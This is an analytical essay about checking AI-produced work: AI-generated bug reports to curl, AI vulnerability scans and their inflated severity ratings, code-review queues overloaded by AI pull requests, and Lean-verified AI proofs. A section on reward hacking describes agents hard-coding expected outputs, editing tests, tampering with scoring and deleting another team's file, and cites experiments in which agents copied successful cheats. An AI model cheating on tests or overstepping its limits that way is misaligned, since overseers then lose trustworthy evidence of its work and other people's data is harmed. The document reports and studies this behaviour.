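In the first half of 2025, the project received about two reports a week. Around 20% were what Stenberg calls AI slop, plausible text that someone had generated and passed on without understanding it. One early example described a flaw in a function that curl doesn't contain and included faked output from a debugging tool as evidence. By early July, only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Reports without obvious signs of AI had also got worse, and Stenberg suspected AI had written many of those too.

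An interview in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* describes senders making no effort on reports that each create a couple of hours of work for the cURL team.

The bounty made this worse. Its average award was about $1,100, so someone who thought a generated report had a 1% chance of being right could expect to gain $11 by sending it, which is a good return when a report takes a minute to produce.

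The project tried several remedies:

- It required reporters to state whether they had used AI, and warned those who had that they would get follow-up questions. OSnews quotes Stenberg's announcement, which added that the team had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. The question relied on the honesty of the people it was meant to catch.
- It banned anyone who sent slop. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, also lowers a user's reputation when a project closes their report as not applicable. Neither matters much to someone who can open a new account the next week.
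- Stenberg published a list of the worst reports, which had more than twenty entries by July 2025. Many reporters use pseudonyms, so being on the list costs them little.

In the inspection game's terms, the penalty for a false report was close to zero. A refundable fee would have created a real penalty. With a hypothetical $20 fee, the person with a 1% chance of being right would lose about $9 on average, while someone with a 50% chance would still gain more than $500. Stenberg considered a fee but thought it hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

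The inspection game also assumes that cheats know they are cheating. Stenberg thought many reporters believed they were helping, and penalties deter such people less because they don't expect to be wrong.

In one week of December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 20. The next week it received nine, one of which was real. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on January 31. Reports became less frequent at first, but Stenberg wrote in an email on February 12 that slop had already arrived in the new inbox.

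AI also helped curl in the same period. In his review of 2025, Stenberg credits AI code analyzers, mainly from the companies ZeroPath and Aisle, with several hundred bug fixes.

### True reports, from March 2026

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg describes a sudden change in March. Reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, but slop had stopped being a problem. The team confirmed 15–16% as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI-written reports became common. Many of the others described real bugs with no security implications. By May the project was getting more than one report a day.

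The next table combines these figures with the estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, assuming seven reports a week in spring 2026 and no change in the time per report.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15.5% |
| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 30–240 | 10–77 |
| Hours of checking per week | 3–24 | 11–84 |
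| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The team now found three times as many vulnerabilities per hour of checking but had to do three and a half times as much checking, so the number of vulnerabilities to repair rose elevenfold. About 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which adds three more repairs a week. Consistent with the formula in the first section, a higher base rate reduces the checking time per good report, but it increases the total workload if each good report creates more work.

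Checking may well have become faster, because AI-written reports now often include a reproducer, a script that triggers the problem on the maintainer's machine. But the reports are very long. One from December 2025 had 736 lines, according to Stenberg's email of December 27.

Quality probably improved more because of better AI tools than because curl ended its bounty. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change. Curl's decision can't explain the change across all those projects. The poll was informal, though, and maintainers with nothing to report had less reason to answer.

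The reports also came in bursts. On one day in May the team received 18, which Stenberg compared to two months' worth in 2024 in an email on May 18. Stenberg was spending almost all working hours on security reports and feared for the health of the other team members. The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Maintainers went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation, and Stenberg later called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Nobody knows yet whether attackers benefited from the break.

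On September 15 the team received its most serious report in years, from a researcher at Anthropic using a new scanning service. The team rated the flaw HIGH, the second-highest of its four severity levels, and moved the next release forward by two weeks. Version 8.23.0 came out on October 14 with fixes for that flaw and 21 lesser ones. By the running totals in Stenberg's release notes, this brought the vulnerabilities fixed in 2026 to 67, compared with nine published in all of 2025.

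Since October 26, curl has asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also see these flaws a few weeks before the fix ships. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, Stenberg describes the policy as a survival strategy and says that the slop reports of 2025 are practically gone.

### Judging how serious a flaw is

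Companies have also scanned curl's code with their own models, and these scans show more clearly how far AI and maintainers disagree. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results.

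The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security team spent a number of hours on them and confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviors that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The analysis also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes, but they had scanned the code first and had more easy bugs to find.

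In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. In an email of June 12, Stenberg counted 22 resulting issues, of which the team confirmed one as a vulnerability.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service, OSS Scanner, produced a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last report described a flaw that didn't exist but that its proposed fix would have introduced.

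So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) pointed to something worth fixing, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. This could explain much of the apparent conflict between AI companies that report very few false positives and maintainers who reject most of what they receive. The 91% helps show whether the model can read code, but a maintainer deciding whether to issue a public security warning will care more about the 11%.

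The 11% also depends on how the team distinguishes vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. It had recently decided to stop treating very unlikely problems as vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as LOW-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. In April, Stenberg had confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was just a bug. He says that human reporters also struggle with this distinction. The maintainers don't know all the ways people use curl, so they can't decide by looking at the damage a flaw would do in practice.

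Rough judgments of severity are easier. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions were below HIGH severity, and researchers almost never understate the severity of what they find. Most of the arguing is over minor flaws. The team can't save time by ignoring them, because CVE rules let somebody else assign a number to a real vulnerability that the project has rejected.

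AI has also rated flaws in other projects as more severe than reviewers and maintainers did. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared later ratings by Claude with those of the maintainers. Among the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

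Some of that difference may come from the maintainers, who have a reason to play down flaws in their own software. But the security firms, which have less reason to, also lowered many of the ratings. Inflated ratings do harm even when every finding is true, because maintainers use severity to decide what to repair first, and the ratings don't help with that if nearly everything is high or critical.

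### Repairing what is true

Anthropic has scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of flaws found and reported. In May 2026 it wrote that progress on software security used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities and was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

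VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and employs Garrity, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by early November Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had made 7,349 of them public. Of the public findings, 217 were marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number of findings reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed at 4,866. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes.

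These numbers suggest two queues. The larger is at Anthropic, where more than 30,000 findings had not reached the public ledger. Garrity quotes Anthropic's explanation that "independent human triage and review is the rate limiting step". The second queue is the 4,866 reports waiting for maintainers. Long waits also waste work, because other people with similar tools find the same flaws in the meantime. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

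But the true number of fixes is almost certainly higher than 217. In September the ledger listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity found that Anthropic updated the ledger only in occasional batches. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found it only partly justified. One problem is that the ledger leaves out vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

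Repair seems to go much faster at organizations with paid staff. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any full year before 2026, and that the company credits language models for the volume. Organizations that can assign paid staff can evidently repair a great many flaws, so the shortage of repair capacity is worst in projects that depend on a few volunteers.

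AI can help with repairs too, but so far maintainers are still needed. Some of the patches that came with the 45 curl findings were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the scan. A fix can also introduce a new flaw or miss a similar one nearby, and researchers now routinely run their models on newly published fixes to look for these problems. Users also have to install a fix after it is released.

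*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or about 1,400 out of 100,000. This is reassuring about the typical flaw, but if the share stayed the same while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws doubled too. Judging severity is also important because maintainers could make far fewer urgent repairs if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit.

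The backlog might be temporary, because software contains a limited number of flaws and better tools also help programmers avoid adding new ones. Stenberg suggests in *Approaching zero bugs?* that if tools had found nearly all the old flaws, new reports would concern only recently written code, and the average age of reported vulnerabilities would fall towards zero. In curl's data, neither the age of vulnerabilities nor the rate of bug fixes had started to fall. The November scan, which found only minor flaws, is a more hopeful sign, but the serious flaw had turned up only two months earlier.

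### How easy it was to confirm a real flaw

Christiano argued that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has correctly identified it. The September report to curl is a good example. People had audited and tested the code for decades without finding the flaw. The report included a complete setup for reproducing it, and the security team confirmed it within hours.

For many reports, however, a maintainer has to confirm that the program behaves as described and also decide whether it should. The three false positives from Mythos were about documented behavior, so no demonstration could have shown that they were vulnerabilities. A maintainer had to compare the behavior with what the curl project promises its users.

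Christiano's argument also covers only correctly identified flaws, and most reports to curl in 2025 did not correctly identify one. To reject a false report, a maintainer has to rule the flaw out, which is harder than confirming a real one. But if true reports are easy to demonstrate, maintainers can avoid much of that work by refusing any report without a working reproducer. Stenberg now asks reporters for a reproducer, and points out that the team otherwise has to write it. Strictly requiring one would once have turned away people who had found a real flaw but couldn't demonstrate it. It would turn away fewer now, since according to Stenberg an AI tool can produce a reproducer from a prompt or two.

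The curl reports don't test Wentworth's worry about flaws that people can't recognize even when someone points them out. Stenberg has seen AI find many new instances of known kinds of error, but no new kinds. If the team dismissed a true report because nobody understood it, it would appear in the statistics as false. Now that curl assesses most reports in public, outsiders can challenge its rejections, and the number it later reverses would give some idea of how often this happens.

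## AI-written code and the people who review it

Programmers who work in teams usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the main version of the program. Bad-faith pull requests are a smaller problem inside a company than they were for curl, because employees have jobs to lose and have to work with the code afterwards. The larger problem is that AI lets each programmer open many more pull requests, and other programmers still have to decide which are fit to merge.

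### What tests and reviewers can establish

A pull request usually goes through two checks, automated tests and human review. Tests are short programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Once someone has written them, a computer can run them in minutes at almost no cost. Passing tests show that the code works on those inputs, but they reveal little about inputs nobody thought of, whether the code will be easy to modify later, or whether the change was a good idea. A human reviewer can judge all of this, but is slow and makes mistakes. Reviewing also teaches the reviewer how the program works, which is useful when it breaks.

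METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI models can do, compared automated tests with human review on the same code. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had written the code to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. The problems in this benchmark come from real open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of these changes. They would have merged only about half of those that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for how often maintainers reject good code, which it measured by including human-written changes in the review.

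The maintainers' objections went beyond style. Many of the rejected changes failed to fix the underlying problem, as The Decoder notes, and others broke unrelated code. So an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark solves roughly 30% of the problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. They also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on their abilities.

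Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often check for the particular solution their author wrote them for. A test that expects a certain error message, for example, will fail a program that words the message differently.

### Passing the test without doing the task

If a test checks that a function returns 9 when given 3, an agent can pass it by writing a function that always returns 9, or by editing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" without necessarily implying that the model intends to deceive.

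How often agents cheat varies widely by model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked last, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

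Besides fooling tests, Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. An automatic check that measured only free space would have passed this run.

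When an agent cheats on tests, a pass becomes weaker evidence that its work is sound, mainly on tasks the agent can't do. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks properly and the tests catch every failure where it doesn't cheat. If it passes a tenth of the remaining tasks by cheating, 64% of its work passes, and 94% of what passes is sound. If it passes all the remaining tasks by cheating, all of its work passes but only 60% is sound.

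Rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.

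Teams can make cheating harder by hiding some tests from agents and preventing agents from editing any of them. But a hidden test covers only the cases its author thought of, so somebody still has to read the code when more is at stake.

### Review as a queue

Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random times, independently of one another. The team reviews them one at a time in order of arrival, and each takes a tenth of a day on average, with a lot of random variation (an exponential distribution). Nobody gives up waiting, and no change comes back for a second review. The mean delay in days, from the opening of a change to the end of its review, is then

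1 / (10 − arrivals per day),

as long as fewer than 10 changes arrive per day.

| Changes opened per day | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 16 | No stable value; the backlog grows by 6 a day |

Review delays become long even before a team reaches its limit, because reviewers who run out of work on a quiet morning can't save that time for a busy afternoon. If a team can review 10 changes a day, a 19% increase in submissions, from 8 to 9.5 a day, quadruples the delay. If AI doubles submissions from 8 to 16 a day, about 120 changes are waiting after 20 working days, which is 12 days of review work.

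Sending changes back also uses up review capacity. If reviewers return one change in ten and the author resubmits it, 8 new changes a day require 8.9 reviews, and the mean delay doubles to a full day, not counting the author's revision time. If they return one in five, 8 new changes require 10 reviews a day, and the backlog never stabilizes. So if AI-written changes are more often faulty, they can overload reviewers even if their number stays the same.

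Real teams are less rigid than this. Several people review at once, urgent changes jump the queue, and reviewers hurry when it gets long. But no team can keep receiving 16 changes a day and reviewing 10. Apart from finding more reviewers who know the code, it has these options:

- Review each change less thoroughly. To get back to a half-day delay, the team has to be able to review 18 changes a day instead of 10. In an eight-hour day, this cuts the time for each from 48 minutes to 27.
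- Ask for smaller changes, which are easier to follow. But splitting 16 changes into 32 halves saves time only if half a change takes less than half as long to review.
- Write more tests, so that broken changes never reach a person. This helps least with faults that tests tend to miss, and models asked to write the tests often get the expected results wrong.
- Use AI reviewers, which respond quickly and cost little, but may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.
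- Merge some changes without review. If 8 of the 16 skip the queue, the other 8 wait half a day, as before. The team then has to decide which changes are safe to leave unread, ideally without reading them.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed an unnamed mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

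The average active developer at the firm opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the firm labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. By then, the firm was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, its main AI tool, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is more than the few cents it costs to draft a contract with AI, but it would pay for very little of a programmer's time.

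AI may not have caused all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

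The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers may use it more. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with developers who hadn't started using AI, give average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

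A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into more pieces, but they don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But AI-written code may be wordier, and He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the added code accomplished.

*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026) reports an earlier, contrasting result from METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They used tools from early 2025, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR's later study of mergeable code suggests that, even with newer tools, developers may still have to spend time turning code that passes its tests into code a maintainer will accept. The age of the code may also matter. The developers in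 the trial worked on mature open-source projects, and at the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

The total number of pull requests at the firm grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

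Because the total tripled, these percentages don't show how the amount of reviewing changed. The next table combines them with the growth in volume, using 100 pull requests in early 2025 as the baseline.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, which is slightly more than the growth in their number. So they didn't stop doing careful work. They did about as much of it per person as before, while the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew ninefold. (A comment is only a rough sign of care, since a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to add, or comment on something trivial.)

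The waiting times fit the queue model. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of pull requests went from first code to merge. It rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. But for pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The firm had shortened the overall wait mainly by letting more changes bypass close review.

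AI-written pull requests spent about 20% longer in human review than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviews may have taken longer because reviewers found the code harder to understand, or because developers used AI for more complicated work.

### What a flat revert rate shows

At this firm, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier pull request, usually because it caused a problem, so one would expect more reverts if lighter review had let in a lot of broken code. He and colleagues treat the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that it can't rule out slower or less visible damage.

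That caution seems right, because a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and finds undoing that change easier than fixing the defect. An undiscovered security hole doesn't cause a revert, and neither does working code that nobody can follow. AI may also have made reverts less common for a given number of defects, because programmers have less reason to undo a whole change when they can generate a repair in a few minutes.

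The share of pull requests that were reverted fell, even though reverts per developer rose by about 40%, because pull requests per developer rose by about 80%. The share is the better measure for judging the average code change, but customers who depend on the software will care more about how many things break in a month.

The rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. Programmers might have been working through old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The data didn't include the firm's bug records, so He and colleagues tried an indirect test. In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature,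 so most of the difference seems to come from their being busier.

This test would miss a lot. It wouldn't count damage that a different colleague repaired or that took a month to appear. AI use was also highest in the last few months of the study, which left little time for slow problems to surface. The test could also count unrelated fixes, because authors opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of all pull requests and the data don't show whether the fix was related to the earlier change.

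Other research is divided. He et al. cite several studies in which AI-written code was more complex or needed more rewriting. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later built on code written with AI help had no more trouble than those who built on other code.

A firm could get better evidence by having an experienced programmer closely examine a random sample of the changes that would otherwise skip human review. The share with serious defects would be a direct estimate of how often the lighter process accepts bad work, at least for defects that a careful reader can find. At 48 minutes each, 200 such reviews would take one person about a month.

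### From code to releases

Merged code still has to be released before most people can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who didn't. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% when developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that work on their own. But with all three, the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases (versions published for others to use) by only 30%.

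Much of the gap between the growth in commits and the growth in releases arises before a reviewer sees the code, though review probably explains some of it. Developers made 2.8 times as many commits and published 1.3 times as many releases. According to LeadDev's account of the study, they also opened 1.65 times as many pull requests, and lines of code rose by 741%. On a proportional (logarithmic) scale, about 70% of the gap between commits and releases arises before a pull request is opened. LeadDev gives the increase in releases as 20% instead of 30%, which would make the share a little over 60%.

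Some of this early loss may still reflect checking. A developer who tries an agent's code, finds that it doesn't work and throws it away has spent effort on verification that review records won't include. The published figures don't separate such discarded code from code that developers never meant to share.

There are other possible explanations:

- Agents might save their work more often, so that each commit contains less. The figures point the other way, since the average number of lines per commit tripled. AI might simply use more lines to do the same thing, though, and then both measures would exaggerate how much it produced.
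- Many projects publish on a schedule and put whatever is ready into the next release. A team that writes twice as many features can ship them all without making any more releases, so the 30% may understate the gain.
- Cheap code encourages experiments, and people now write small programs for a single use. These can be valuable to their authors without ever leading to a release.
- Somebody has to decide what to build, agree on it with colleagues, and find users. AI that only writes code does little to speed this up.

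Demirer and colleagues favor an explanation close to the last one. They argue that production depends on its weakest link, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would be needed in fixed proportions. To see what 0.25 implies, let *A* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of other, human work, and give them equal weight in the standard formula for output:

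(0.5*A*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If *A* and *H* both start at 1, multiplying coding by 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and unlimited coding would raise it by 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but it shows how a huge gain at one stage can lead to a much smaller gain in final output. The estimate doesn't identify which human work is scarce. It could be review, design, or talking to customers, and hiring reviewers would help only if it is review.

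The release schedule can't explain everything, because Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but they found no increase in total usage. Low demand is a plausible reason. People have limited time for apps, and a good new app may mostly draw users away from older ones, which would benefit those users without changing total usage.

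Figures on how much code AI writes are therefore a poor measure of how much useful software it produces. Anthropic disclosed in documents for its stock-market listing in October 2026 that its model Claude now writes about 90% of its code (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), citing a revised version of the filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions in September and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

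If an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reviewing about as much code as they wrote, reviewing 45 times as much now would take 45 hours a day. So either machines do most of the checking, or people check only a small part of the code, or much of it doesn't need checking because it is experimental and soon discarded. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes, so we can't tell from them how well Anthropic checks the code it depends on.

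## AI-written proofs and research papers

A mathematical proof covers every case, while a program's tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. If the proof is written in a formal language, a computer can confirm each step, so nobody has to trust the author or check only a sample. AI systems now write such proofs, and in November 2026 they settled two famous open problems. Most research papers contain no formal proof, so people still have to judge them by reading.

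### How a proof checker works

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A user writes a statement, such as "*a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all whole numbers *a* and *b*", and then a proof. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, each of which must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a short list of rules. One rule is that if *A* is true and *A* implies *B*, then *B* is true. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

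Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's kernel must accept every proof before anyone considers it correct. A false theorem therefore won't be accepted even if the rest of Lean contains mistakes or the person or AI that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest. The work of checking a proof depends on its length and hardly at all on who wrote it. The kernel rejects subtle errors as well as crude ones because both break its rules, whereas the language-model judges described earlier missed more errors when a stronger model had written the answer.

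Until recently, writing a proof in this form took the most work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days, with 13 million lines. AI-written proofs are wordy (another one shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning), so line counts exaggerate the difference, but the saving in human work is still very large. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their papers verified.

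A check that accepts no bad proofs also removes the problem of low base rates. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Suppose there was one candidate proof per problem and 10% were right. The imperfect check from the first section, which accepts 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, would accept as many wrong proofs as right ones. With a proof checker, the failed attempts use computing time but don't make the accepted proofs less reliable.

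### The proof of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from any square table of numbers (a matrix). For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

To compute the permanent of a larger table, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible picks. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut computes its determinant in a few thousand operations, because so much cancels out. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* rows, or about a million for 20 rows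 and 10³⁰ for 100.

Valiant conjectured that additions and multiplications alone can never compute the permanent quickly. An algebraic circuit starts from the entries of the table and some constants, and at each step adds or multiplies two earlier results. VP is the class of polynomials that such circuits can compute in a number of steps below a fixed power of *n*. (The polynomials' degree and number of variables also have to stay below a fixed power.) VNP is the class of polynomials of the form

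*f*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*, *e*),

where *g* is in VP and the sum runs over every way of setting the extra variables *e* to 0 or 1. With *m* extra variables, the sum has 2<sup>*m*</sup> terms. Valiant showed that if the permanent had small circuits, so would everything else in VNP. The exception is number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent is just the determinant.

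Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> steps for large *n*, where *c* is some positive constant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. A fixed power *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*, while the exponent in Anthropic's bound is *c*(log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> times log *n*, and *c*(log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> eventually exceeds any *k*, though slowly. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the bound would reach *n*² at *n* = 256 and *n*³ only at about 134 million. The proof therefore rules out every fast circuit, but the bound is still far below the 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps of the best known method.

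Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, the kind of argument Turing used for the halting problem. He explains that the result doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, which may make them much weaker than ordinary computers. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95% to 96%.

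Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Faisal notes in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that no mathematician had checked the proof by hand when Anthropic released its paper. But Aaronson points out that the Lean version certifies the proof's correctness well beyond what a journal normally requires.

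The kernel can't check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. A person has to confirm that the Lean definitions of a circuit and of the permanent are the usual ones, and that the formal theorem makes no extra assumptions. If the definition of a circuit left out multiplication, for example, the theorem would be true but worthless, because even the permanent of a 2×2 matrix, *ad* + *bc*, can't be computed with additions alone.

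### Reading the formal statement

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of how a theorem can be misstated. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false if written in Lean for all natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because no proof of the false statement will pass Lean's kernel. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents both above 3 and below 3, it could be proved in one line because no such exponents exist.

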